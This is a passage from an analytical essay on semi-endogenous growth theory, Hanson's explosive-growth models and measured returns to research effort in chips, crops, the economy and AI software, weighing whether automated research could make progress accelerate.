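It is hard to choose between these accounts using productivity data. Trammell and Korinek observe that a standard estimate of r cannot show whether λ and 1−φ are both high or both low. Erdil and colleagues add that in many fields, no available measure of research effort fits the record significantly better than assuming λ = 0. This looks more like a weakness of the data than evidence that research effort has no effect, since many explanations can fit a short and fairly smooth series. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, consider semi-endogenous theory the better account and cite studies in which it fits recent data best, though other tests have favoured models like Young's. Semi-endogenous theory also has some historical support, because the same equation can explain why growth accelerated for thousands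 of years and then stopped accelerating.

### Doubling the researchers once

Suppose φ is below 1, technology is growing by 2 percent a year, and the number of researchers suddenly doubles, then goes on growing at its old rate. Growth immediately rises by a factor of 2^λ. For λ = 0.75, that factor is 1.68, so growth rises to 3.4 percent. Technology then becomes more advanced than it would have been, which makes further percentage gains harder, and growth falls back.

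Growth returns to 2 percent once A^(1−φ) is 2^λ times what it would have been, because this cancels the effect of the extra researchers. Technology is then 2^(λ/(1−φ)), or 2^r, times what it would have been. The table compares φ = 0, where r is 0.75, with φ = 0.5, where r is 1.5. The lead in the table is the percentage by which technology exceeds its old path.

| Years after the doubling | Growth, φ = 0 | Lead, φ = 0 | Growth, φ = 0.5 | Lead, φ = 0.5 |
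|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |
| 10 | 3.0% | 12% | 3.2% | 13% |
| 35 | 2.5% | 34% | 2.8% | 44% |
| 100 | 2.1% | 59% | 2.4% | 105% |
| Eventually | 2.0% | 68% | 2.0% | 183% |

The initial jump is the same in both columns because it depends only on λ. Even after ten years, an observer would struggle to tell the two cases apart, although the final lead in one is almost three times that in the other. A burst of progress after a rise in research funding therefore provides some evidence about λ but very little about φ, and r depends on both.

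The adjustment is slow here because technology grows slowly. In a field that grew by 35 percent a year, the same adjustment would happen 17.5 times as fast, reaching the values in the hundred-year row in less than six years.

This model supports Hanson's doubt that twice as many hardware researchers would halve the doubling time. With λ = 0.75, a doubling time of 24 months would fall to about 14 months, then lengthen again as the designs got harder. An immediate halving would require λ = 1, and it would not last if φ were below 1.

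### When technology supplies the researchers

So far the researchers have come from outside the equation. The feedback loop closes if better technology increases their number. In the simplest version, research effort grows in proportion to technology, so S = c · A for some constant c. Substituting this into the idea production function gives

dA/dt = δ · c^λ · A^(λ+φ)

and, after dividing by A,

growth rate = δ · c^λ · A^(λ+φ−1)

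The last exponent determines whether progress accelerates. If λ + φ is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as technology improves. If it equals 1, growth is exponential, and if it is less than 1, the growth rate falls. The condition λ + φ > 1 is the same as λ > 1−φ, which means r > 1 when φ is below 1.

The one-off doubling explains why the threshold is at 1. Doubling the researchers eventually gives r extra doublings of technology. In a closed loop, those bring r extra doublings of researchers, which bring r² more doublings of technology, then r³ in the next round, and so on. Each round is larger than the last if r is above 1, but if r is 0.75, the rounds shrink and their sum is finite.

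The sum can be large even when it is finite. If r is 0.75, a one-off doubling of research effort eventually produces three doublings of technology, making it eight times higher, compared with 1.68 times higher without the feedback. Trammell and Korinek find a similar amplification of ordinary growth. If r is one third, a commonly cited figure for the whole economy, technology grows at a third of the rate of population growth when people do the research. Automating research would raise this to half the rate of population growth, but would not make growth explode.

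When r is above 1, it is also possible to calculate the date at which the formula breaks down. Write k for λ + φ − 1 and g₀ for the initial growth rate. The solution is

A(t) = A₀ / (1 − k · g₀ · t)^(1/k)

which becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(k · g₀). With λ = 0.75 and φ = 0.5, r is 1.5 and k is 0.25. Take an initial growth rate of 35 percent a year, which is about the rate of something that doubles every two years. The formula then diverges after 1/(0.25 × 0.35), or about 11.4 years. The first three doublings take 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3 years, and technology is a thousand times better after about 9.4 years.

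With φ = 0 and the same initial growth rate, r is 0.75, and the first three doublings take 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1 years. The first doubling in the other case takes 1.8 years, so the two cases look much alike at first. By the time the other case diverges, technology with φ = 0 has improved sixteenfold. A thousandfold improvement takes about 53 years.

The same value of r can produce very different speeds, depending on whether λ and 1−φ are both high or both low. If λ were 0.075 and φ were 0.95, r would still be 1.5, but k would be only 0.025. Starting from the same 35 percent, the formula would take about 114 years to diverge, and growth would look almost exactly exponential for the first couple of decades. Even an exact measurement of r could therefore leave the time until an explosion uncertain by a factor of ten.

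The threshold also changes if research effort does not rise one for one with technology. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an economy in which machines do all the work and the extra output pays for more machines in both production and research. Technology then increases research effort more than proportionally, because it also increases the stock of machines that produce the output. Growth explodes in their model if r plus the exponent on capital in production is above 1. With r at about 0.32, a capital exponent just over 0.68 is enough. An r below 1 is therefore evidence against an explosion driven by research alone, but not against one in which machines have also taken over production.

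### The series of doublings again

Yudkowsky's four-year calculation fits this framework. If the first doubling takes two years and each doubling takes m times as much thinking as the last, his series reaches infinite speed in 4/(2−m) years, but only if m is below 2.

In the idea production function, each doubling of technology takes a fixed group of researchers 2^(1−φ) times as much thinking as the last, so m = 2^(1−φ). Yudkowsky's assumption that m is 1 therefore amounts to Romer's assumption that φ is 1, and Jones's evidence counts against it. At φ = 0.5, m is about 1.4, and the series of doubling times still converges, to 6.8 years. At φ = 0, m is 2 and growth is only exponential.

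λ is missing from this calculation because the researchers become faster, not more numerous. A single group that thinks twice as fast does two years of work in one, with no additional duplication. If technology increases only the speed of thought, growth explodes for any φ above 0. If it increases only the number of researchers, λ + φ has to exceed 1, which is harder to achieve when λ is below 1. So a loop that fails with more researchers might succeed with faster ones, as long as their experiments and equipment sped up too.

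### Population and ideas over the long run

In *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer applied to most of human history a loop in which people produce ideas, ideas increase the food supply, and more food supports more people. He combined this loop with Thomas Malthus's theory that population grows until income per person is back near subsistence.

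The simplest form of the model implies that a population twice as large should grow twice as fast. Kremer compared this with estimates of world population and found that the growth rate had been roughly proportional to population for most of the record. Jones notes that a model of this kind with φ below 1 also fits the history, so explaining the long acceleration does not require Romer's strong assumption.

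The Malthusian loop was also unusually strong. Suppose that output depends on technology, people and a fixed amount of land, and that the exponent on people is two thirds. If technology doubles, the land can support eight times as many people at the old income, since the additional people also produce food. Research effort then rises with the cube of technology, and r only has to exceed one third for growth to explode. An economy with a fairly low r could therefore have accelerated for thousands of years, so the acceleration is not evidence that r was above 1.

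World population figures alone are weak support for the theory, because population and technology could have risen together for other reasons. Kremer's more interesting test compares regions that lost contact around 10,000 BC, when the ice sheets melted and the sea covered the land bridges between them. If ideas come from people, the regions that began with more land and more people should have made more progress on their own. By 1500, the combined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed in order by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. The population of tiny Flinders Island had died out.

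This order matches the theory, but there are only five cases. The larger landmasses also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so they may have progressed faster for reasons other than the number of inventors.

The theory works less well for individual countries. China had far more people than Britain in the eighteenth century, but the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. Romer argued that the relevant input is trained people rather than total population. Erdil and Besiroglu give some weight to theories in which institutions, such as secure property rights, are the more basic cause of growth. If those theories are right, more researchers alone might speed up progress much less than Kremer's model suggests.

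### Fitting a curve to world output

David Roodman extended the exercise from population to world output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). A simple power law fits estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC quite well. A closed loop with a high enough r produces this kind of curve. Extended into the future, the curve goes to infinity by 2047. Davidson reproduces Roodman's result in the Open Philanthropy report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021).

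Davidson does not treat this as a forecast. For the next few years, he puts more weight on the steady growth of the past 150 years, because those data are more recent and better. The further ahead he looks, the more weight he puts on the longer record. He also writes that many other simple curves fitted to the same data give explosive growth within a few decades. This adds less support than it might seem, because the curves all extend the same acceleration and none accounts for the fall in birth rates.

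The early data are also poor, because nobody counted the world's population or measured its output in 5000 BC. For most of the period, output estimates are largely population estimates multiplied by a guess at income per person. A good fit to early output therefore adds little independent evidence beyond the fit to population.

Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argued that these figures are too unreliable to establish a smooth acceleration. The record might equally consist of long periods of roughly steady growth separated by a few jumps, such as the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution. We would expect a smooth acceleration if more people kept finding ideas faster. A few jumps would instead suggest that growth sped up because of particular changes in how people lived and worked, and a theory based on the number of researchers would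 leave most of the acceleration unexplained.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that people can reasonably disagree about the data but think the model captures the main pattern. That seems fair if the pattern is that growth is much faster now than in ancient times, which no plausible revision of the figures would overturn. But it overstates how well the model captures the exact shape of the curve, which both the value of r and the date of 2047 depend on.

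### How falling birth rates changed the equation

The power law fails for the most recent period, and the theory can explain why. Once birth rates fell in the richer countries, output no longer determined the number of people. In the equation, S stopped depending on A and went back to growing at a rate n that technology did not control, so g = r · n replaced the closed-loop formula. Growth is then steady instead of accelerating, even though the exponents are the same.

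Davidson describes the modern economy as a balance between a growing number of researchers and diminishing returns to research. This explains why growth stopped accelerating without any sudden loss of inventiveness. It also explains why Jones found that the number of American researchers rose fivefold while the growth rate stayed constant. The additional researchers were just enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research.

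The balance cannot last in its present form. World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half. The number of researchers kept rising faster than the population because countries sent a larger share of their people into research and educated them for longer, but neither trend can continue forever. Jones estimates that these changes, together with a better allocation of people to jobs, have kept American growth well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years. On this view, America's steady 2 percent economic growth came partly from a long series of one-time gains that raised income without raising its long-run growth rate, and growth could slow markedly when those gains run out.

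Davidson considers both stagnation and explosive growth plausible. In the semi-endogenous model, growth fades if the number of researchers stops rising. If technology again increases the number of researchers, as it did before birth rates fell, the outcome depends on how strongly it does so and on r.

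## Hanson's models of explosive growth

Robin Hanson spent much of the 1990s arguing that machines would not set off runaway progress by improving their own design, but he also forecast economic growth far faster than any on record. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000), a post announcing a new version of one of his papers, he wrote that he "basically" predicted a singularity in the next century.

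The two positions are compatible because Hanson's forecasts do not depend on researchers finding ideas faster and faster. His models from 1998 to 2000, none of which contains an idea production function, cover what would have to happen to the return on investment for growth to explode, what would follow if machines did ordinary jobs, and what past economic revolutions suggest about the next one.

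### The return on investment

Computing power was doubling every two years in the 1990s, while consumption per person took about 35. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what it would take for the whole economy to grow as fast as computing. He treated research as one investment among many. Factories, schooling and laboratories all count as capital, and people can use capital either to make things they consume or to make more capital. The model has four equations:

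r_m = p + a·g

A = A(s)

r_m = i·A

g + n = s·A

- r_m is the market return on investment. Investors demand more of it when consumption per person grows faster (g), because people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to put off spending. p is the rate at which they discount the future, about 3 percent a year, and a is their aversion to risk, about 1.
- A is the total yearly return on the worst project that still gets funding. (In the idea production function, A meant the level of technology.) It depends on s, the share of the world's capital that goes into making more capital.
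- i is the share of that return that the investor keeps. If i is 0.5, half the benefit goes to other people, such as rivals who copy the idea.
- n is population growth. Total consumption grows at g + n, which has to equal the share of capital reinvested times the return on it.

Hanson derived the 3 percent discount rate from an evolutionary argument. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so natural selection should favour parents who value a gain to a child, one generation later, half as much as a gain to themselves. If a generation lasts 23 years, the value placed on a future gain falls by about 3 percent for each year of delay.

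The first and third equations give A = (p + ag)/i. Substituting this into the fourth gives g + n = s(p + ag)/i, and solving for g gives

g = (sp − in)/(i − as)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by i shows that s and i affect g only through their ratio. For 1995, Hanson used p = 3 percent, n = 1.4 percent, a = 1 and s/i = 0.68. The numerator is then 0.64 percent and the denominator 0.32, so g is 2 percent, which matches his figure for that year. The essay gives the numerator as s(p − n), which would make g 3.4 percent, the growth rate of total consumption, including population growth.

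When a is 1, the first equation reduces to g = r_m − 3 percent, so each extra percentage point of market return adds one percentage point of growth. The table shows what this implies if population growth stays at 1.4 percent.

| Market return | Growth per person | s/i |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 68% |
| 8% | 5% | 80% |
| 16% | 13% | 90% |
| 32% | 29% | 95% |
| 160% | 157% | 99% |

Hanson used "singularity" to mean very large growth in consumption per person. The formula produces this only when s is close to i/a, which makes the denominator close to zero. Since s cannot exceed 1, i has to be below a. If a is 1, investment must therefore, on balance, benefit people who did not invest. If investors gained partly at other people's expense and i were 1.25, s/i could never exceed 0.8, and growth could not exceed 5 percent. Romer's inventors earn nothing from the ideas they inspire in others, which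 suggests that i is below 1, at least for research. Population growth also has to stay below about 3 percent, although the essay prints this inequality the wrong way round.

Hanson lists the closeness of s to i as a separate condition and says that it requires careful balance, but it is less of a coincidence than that suggests. If the worst project that got funded paid a very high return, people would save more until s was close to i. The condition that is hard to meet is that the worst funded project pays such a high return.

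### Why the worst project matters

Suppose investors fund a thousand projects, and the worst of them pays 5 percent. If an invention triples the return on the best hundred, the worst project still pays 5 percent. Someone with another dollar to invest still can't earn more than 5 percent on it, so the market return doesn't change.

Hanson argued that competition uses up most of the growth that the hundred improved projects might otherwise add. Few people hold a long-term right to a project, so rivals can launch it first. If a new kind of car would pay 20 percent to whoever launched it in ten years, a rival could launch it in nine and accept 17, and another could go earlier still, until the project paid only the market return. Microsoft's dominance of operating systems gave it many attractive investments, but rivals had already spent heavily competing for that position. The argument is weaker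 where few firms can compete, since a firm with an input that nobody else has could keep the high return and reinvest it.

A technology therefore has to improve nearly every kind of capital at once, and Hanson doubted that any single technology could do so quickly. He wrote that even if power stations produced electricity almost for free, the economy would change little at first, because most of what consumers pay for electricity goes toward transporting it.

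Hanson thought that all new technologies together might cause explosive growth, even though a single one would not. He calculated s/i from past growth rates and got 13 percent for 1750, 34 for 1825, 50 for 1905 and 68 for 1995. If this trend continued, s/i would reach nearly 100 percent around 2150, and growth would become explosive. In a comment published with Hanson's essay, Nick Bostrom objected that only three of these data points were reliable, and that people might save more just because wars, plagues and kings had become less likely to take their savings. Hanson did not dispute that the extrapolation was "especially problematic".

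Hanson also did not measure s/i directly. In his equations it equals total growth divided by the market return, so the rising line mostly reflects the rise in growth. World population growth has since fallen to about 1 percent a year. If consumption per person still grew by 2 percent a year, s/i would now be 60 percent, lower than in 1995.

The essay offers a useful test for claims about machine researchers, which is whether their discoveries would raise the return on almost everything people invest in. It contains little evidence that they would or would not. The curve A(s) rises as technology improves and falls as people use up the best projects, and Hanson left open which effect is larger.

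### Machines that do ordinary work

Hanson ended the essay by asking anyone who expected one technology to cause explosive growth to explain, in standard economic terms, how it would meet his conditions. By September 1998, the month of his exchange with Yudkowsky, he had made such a case himself in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, where he considered machines that can do any job a person can.

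Such machines would affect more of the economy than other inventions do. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, as Hanson later pointed out in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). Advanced nanotechnology, by contrast, would mainly cheapen the capital used in manufacturing, which accounted for less than 10 percent of American output.

The simplest version of the model has one production equation:

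Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is output, A is again the level of technology, and L is labour, which consists of people plus any machines intelligent enough to replace them. M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent.

At first an intelligent machine costs more than the worker it could replace, so nobody builds one. Ordinary computers make people more productive, and wages rise with output per person. Eventually computers become so cheap that a machine worker costs less than a human one. Investors then build machine workers until a machine and a person earn the same for the same work. After that, wages fall as fast as computer prices do.

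The switch changes the formula for growth. Write c for the yearly rate at which computer prices fall. Before machine workers,

growth = (technology growth + α · population growth + γ · c) / (1 − β − γ)

and afterwards,

growth = (technology growth + (α + γ) · c) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson set α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02. He assumed that population grows by 1.5 percent a year and technology by 1 percent, and that computer prices halve every two years, which makes c about 35 percent. With continuous compounding, the first formula gives output growth of 4.3 percent a year, so output doubles every 16 years. The second gives 45 percent a year, so output doubles every 18 months.

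The numerator rises about fivefold because falling computer prices now make labour cheaper too. The denominator falls by about half because labour, like capital, now accumulates with output. The second change adds little growth on its own. If computer prices stopped falling, the same formulas would give growth of 2.9 percent before machine workers and 4.3 percent afterwards.

Nearly all of the tenfold increase therefore depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. Hanson assumed that they would, and his model doesn't include the research that makes them cheaper. If ideas get harder to find, prices might fall more slowly, though a much richer economy could also pay for much more research. Even if the fall slowed considerably, so that prices halved every five years, growth would still be about 21 percent.

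The number of machine workers grows even faster than output. When output grows by 45 percent a year and computer prices fall by 35 percent, the number of machine workers grows by 80 percent a year and doubles about every ten months. Ord calls this a labour explosion. Income per worker falls, but people who own a constant share of the world's capital can still get rich quickly.

### How much the result depends on its assumptions

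Hanson called his parameters conservative. If all three exponents are raised by 20 percent, and technology growth is lowered so that the economy starts at about the same growth rate, the doubling time falls below six months. If the exponents are instead lowered by 20 percent, again adjusting technology growth, the doubling time is almost three years, and the economy still grows several times faster than today's. If people keep some jobs because customers want a human to serve them, and the exponent on human labour falls only to 0.05, the doubling time is 27 months and wages keep rising with output.

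The sudden switch is also unrealistic, because computers take over jobs gradually. Hanson therefore built a version of the model with a range of jobs, in which computers first take the ones where people have the smallest advantage. Each job a computer takes makes the remaining human jobs more valuable, so automation can raise wages for a long time before it lowers them. Still, if people's advantage over computers is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th, computers could go from doing a quarter of jobs to three quarters in just four years. But this calculation assumes that output per person is already growing by 22 percent a year, so it doesn't explain how the speed-up begins.

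Hanson came closest to a self-accelerating loop in a variant where technology improves with experience. Each doubling of everything the world has ever produced raises general technology by about 17 percent, and each doubling of experience with computers cuts their cost by about 46 percent. He chose these rates to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. If machines take over enough work to lower the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time falls to 13 months. At 0.24, growth has no steady rate and keeps accelerating.

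It is hard to believe that an explosion would start when machines take over 4% of human work, since ordinary automation has probably gone that far before. The chosen rates happen to put the economy very close to the threshold. Hanson preferred the version with assumed technical progress because he did not want readers to think his conclusion came from a peculiar model, and that seems the right choice.

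### Hunting, farming and industry

In his reply to Bostrom, Hanson said he was replacing the line to 2150 with a model of a much longer record. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised several times up to December 2000) uses 54 estimates of world output going back two million years, most of them from the economic historian Brad De Long. It describes the record as a series of modes, long periods in which output grows at a roughly constant rate until a faster-growing kind of economy overtakes the old one.

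Hanson fitted two curves. One is a sum of exponentials, and the other has an extra parameter for each transition that sets how sudden or gradual the switch is. In the table, a mode begins when it becomes the largest part of the economy.

| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Begins | Doubling time, adjustable transitions | Begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
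| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| No clear name | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The simple sum needs the 58-year mode only because industry replaced farming more slowly than a sum without that mode can match. Hanson preferred the other curve, in which farming replaced hunting quickly because both needed the same land and labour, while industry replaced farming gradually because the two complemented each other.

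He then assumed that the next jump would resemble the earlier ones. The preferred curve gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and the simple sum gives about 18 days to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), which first announced the idea, gave a range of one month to four years. The two curves fit the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 percent for the simple sum and 1.7 percent for the preferred curve, so the precise forecast of weeks depends on the choice of curve. In April 2000 Hanson called his forecast "fantastic and radical", and in the abstract of the final version he claimed only that history "weakly suggests" it.

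Hanson's 2008 article uses rounder figures. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, so growth sped up about 250-fold and then 60-fold. The article says another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. But dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives a range of about three weeks to three months. The article's range follows only if industry's doubling time is 6.3 years, as in Hanson's preferred curve.

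That curve has since predicted growth poorly. It puts the middle of the industrial transition in 2020, with growth speeding up from a doubling every 15 years towards one every 6.3. But according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, which is slower than the 15-year rate.

### What two jumps can support

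Three economies give only two jumps in growth rate. If jump sizes are random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, jumps of 60-fold and 250-fold imply an even chance that the next one will be between about 35-fold and 420-fold. The 90 percent range is far wider, from a slowdown to a twentieth of today's growth rate up to a 300,000-fold acceleration. Hanson sometimes counted the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, as an earlier growth mode. This adds a jump of about 150-fold and narrows the 90 percent range to between 11-fold and 1,500-fold, but he conceded that brain size is not obviously comparable with economic output. All these ranges apply only if there is another jump.

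The size of the jump in growth rate from hunting to farming is uncertain. Hanson's estimate is based on the early human population growing from about 10,000 two million years ago to 4 million by the start of farming. If the same growth had happened over the last 200,000 years instead, the hunting economy would have doubled ten times as fast, and the jump to farming would have been about 25-fold.

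Applied in 1700, using only data from the hunting and farming eras, the method would have predicted that farming would last until roughly the year 3100, because hunting had lasted about nine doublings. It would also have predicted that the next economy would double every three or four years. The method would have been right that a large acceleration was possible, but industry arrived more than a thousand years before the predicted date, and output has since doubled about every 15 years.

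Hanson ran a milder test by fitting his curves to data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, very close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred curve predicted only 22-fold. The simple sum's success shows only that the curve could follow a growth mode already under way, which is much easier than predicting a new one.

His dates for the next transition also vary widely. The hunting era lasted nine doublings and the farming era seven, and the industrial era had reached ten by 2008, so he wrote that the world seemed "already overdue" for a transition. A comparison with the 16 doublings of brain size gives a date of about 2075. In the machine intelligence paper, he cited an early version of the projection with a median date of around 2025 for a switch to doubling every year or two, which has not happened.

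The curves also lack a convincing mechanism. A sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that every growth mode existed from the beginning but was at first too small to notice. If the industrial economy had always doubled every 15 years, however, its output in the year 1003 would have been far less than a millionth of one person's subsistence income. Hanson suggested instead that a new mode becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. That is more plausible, but nobody knows what the next threshold is.

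The main alternative to Hanson's models is a single, smoothly accelerating curve. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2000) fitted one to population and output and found a singularity around 2052, give or take ten years. Hanson rejected a simple curve like this because its average error was 10 percent, but his own curves had eight adjustable parameters and would fit better for that reason alone. In the discussion of Garfinkel's review of economic history, Roodman objected that Hanson had not specified what kind of random errors his model allows, so nobody can properly test the fit. But when Roodman fitted his own smooth curve to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was higher than the curve predicted, which gives some support to the idea of distinct jumps. Garfinkel thought that growth before modern times might not have followed any neat pattern.

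In his blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson looked for archaeological support for his model, which implies that growth sped up gradually between 100,000 and 5,000 years ago, without a sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago. He cited stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than any previously known and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later villages. Both finds count against a sudden revolution, but we would also expect them if growth had followed a smoothly accelerating curve.

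In the 2008 article, Hanson named machine workers as the most likely cause of the next jump. In addition to the effects in his earlier model, he expected computers to improve faster as they were used more heavily. He said the forecast does not depend on how quickly the machines become more intelligent. But under his main assumptions, the machine intelligence model gives a doubling time of 18 months, roughly 20 to 80 times longer than the week to a month he estimated from history. Only the variant that includes learning from experience could approach a doubling time that short.

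Davidson draws the more modest conclusion from the same history that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another acceleration, since growth has sped up greatly before for reasons economists do not fully understand. Two past jumps in the growth rate are enough to support that claim, but not a predicted doubling time of weeks.

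## What has been measured about the returns to research effort

Hanson's growth curves don't show whether machine researchers could cause the next acceleration. That depends largely on r, the returns to research effort, which must exceed 1 for research alone to keep progress accelerating. Economists have the data to estimate r for chips, crops and the whole American economy. Estimates for AI software are more recent and much less reliable.

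### How to estimate r

When research effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows r times as fast. The simplest estimate of r is therefore the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and recommend it only for rough estimates, because it assumes that both growth rates have been steady for a long time. Suppose a field has λ = 0.75 and φ = 0.5, which makes r 1.5, and that effort has long grown by 5 percent a year and technology by 7.5 percent. If funders start to expand the workforce by 20 percent a year, technology at first still grows by 7.5 percent, so the ratio of the two growth rates drops to 0.38. It climbs back to 1.5 only as technology speeds up. If the workforce instead stops growing, technology keeps improving for years and the ratio becomes infinite.

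The value of r also depends on the units used to measure technology. The number of transistors that fit in a square centimetre of chip grows twice as fast as the number that fit along a centimetre, so r is twice as high with the first measure. For the feedback loop, technology should be measured so that doubling it doubles research effort. In AI software, that measure is roughly how much research AI can do on a fixed stock of chips.

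### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known measurements of the returns to research effort. It calculates research effort by dividing research spending by the average income of men with a college degree. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired, although some of it paid for equipment. The method partly allows for a decline in researchers' ability, since less able researchers earn less and so add less to the total. The paper defines research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by research effort.

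Bloom and colleagues measured research effort on chips using the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. Effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8 percent a year. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, or growing 35 percent a year. Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares total factor productivity across the American economy with investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research but also includes software, books, music and films. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3 percent a year, while productivity growth has slowed somewhat. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but research productivity for these crops fell by about 5 percent a year.

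"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compared the decline in deaths from cancer and heart disease with the amount of research on each, and found that research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year. The number of new drugs per unit of research effort fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2014. These results can't be converted into r, the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, because neither a count of drugs nor a fall in a death rate measures a level of technology that could double.

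Studies of single fields help to choose between theories of growth. The research effort spent on improving chips and most of the crops rose a lot, so Young's explanation that firms spread research over more and more products cannot account for those fields. If it were right, the effort spent on any one product might not have risen at all.

*Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports β, the percentage by which research productivity falls for each 1 percent of technological progress. The calculation sets λ to 1, so β equals 1−φ and r equals 1/β. This choice does not bias r, since a lower λ would reduce the estimate of 1−φ in the same proportion. The table converts the appendix's figures to r. Those figures are based on the assumption that wages for graduates of constant ability grew one percentage point a year faster than recorded, because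 the average ability of college students has probably fallen over time.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 6 |
| Productivity of the chip industry | 1975–2011 | −4.6% | 3 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 0.4 |
| US farming, US research | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 0.6 |
| US farming, global research | 1980–2010 | −4.5% | 0.4 |
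| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −8.9% to −5.2% | 0.2–0.3 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −6.3% to −3.4% | 0.2–0.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −5.1% to −2.3% | 0.2–0.4 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −2.4% to +2.3% | 0.6 or undefined |

The ranges for single crops come from counting research effort as either plant breeding alone or plant breeding plus crop protection. For cotton, research productivity rises under the wider count, so the formula gives no sensible value of r.

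Without the wage adjustment, r is about 5 for chip density and 0.32 for the whole economy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, summarises the survey by Erdil and colleagues in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which gives a lower re-estimate of 0.25 for the economy.

### What the steady pace of chips implies

In 1998, Hanson suggested that designing hardware was getting harder, but he had no figures on how fast the number of hardware researchers had grown. Figures from the study by Bloom and colleagues support his suggestion. If the difficulty had stayed constant, 18 times the research effort would have made chip density grow 18 times as fast.

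But the same figures are favourable to Yudkowsky's loop. Chip density doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about 4.2 times. Each doubling of density therefore took about 14 percent more research than the last, far less than the 100 percent increase at which the loop stops accelerating. At that threshold, research effort would have risen about three-million-fold over the period.

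Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the study, makes a similar point. It counts 25 doublings of chip density since the early 1970s, an increase of about 32 million times, and argues that no one should be surprised that the next doubling takes 25 times as many researchers. Its figures differ a little from those of Bloom and colleagues but also give an r of about 5.

If each doubling takes 14 percent more thinking than the last, Yudkowsky's series of doubling times adds up to 4.7 years instead of four. Hanson's observation therefore refutes the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking, but the increase is far too small to stop the feedback loop.

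This conclusion depends little on which research one counts. If firms' spending counts only in proportion to their share of semiconductor patents, effort rose eightfold and r is about 7. A broader count gives a 26-fold rise and an r of 4.6. Even Intel's research alone, which rose 347-fold from a tiny base, gives an r of 2.6. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite Davidson's earlier estimates of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, but warn that both may be somewhat too high.

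Hanson's other explanation, that extra researchers made little difference, is harder to rule out. If chips would have improved at the same pace without them, dividing one growth rate by the other doesn't measure the returns to research. But this explanation seems unlikely, because chip firms treated the two-year doubling as a target and multiplied their research spending to meet it. The target would also explain why the doubling time stayed so steady while the work got harder.

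Some of the progress in chips probably came from research outside the industry, for example in materials science. Bloom and colleagues point out that this help cannot explain their result, because it would make chip research look more productive, not less. But it does make an r of 5 a poor forecast for machines that design chips. If machines took over chip research while the other fields carried on at their old pace, the outside help would no longer keep up, and progress would be slower than an r of 5 implies.

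For the whole economy, r is between 0.25 and 0.4, so a loop in which machines do only the research would die away. Chip research has an r more than ten times as high as research in general, so neither figure is a reliable guide to fields where nobody has measured r.

### Estimates for AI software

If the feedback loop runs on a fixed stock of chips, the relevant measure is the returns to research on AI software, which includes algorithms, training methods and training data.

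The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test each proposed change. Erdil and colleagues converted the resulting gains in playing strength into equivalent savings in computing time, and used the number of tests as their measure of research effort. They estimate r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, giving a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. Because the tests are experiments that take computing power, the estimate may reflect the returns to running more experiments as much as the returns to having more researchers.

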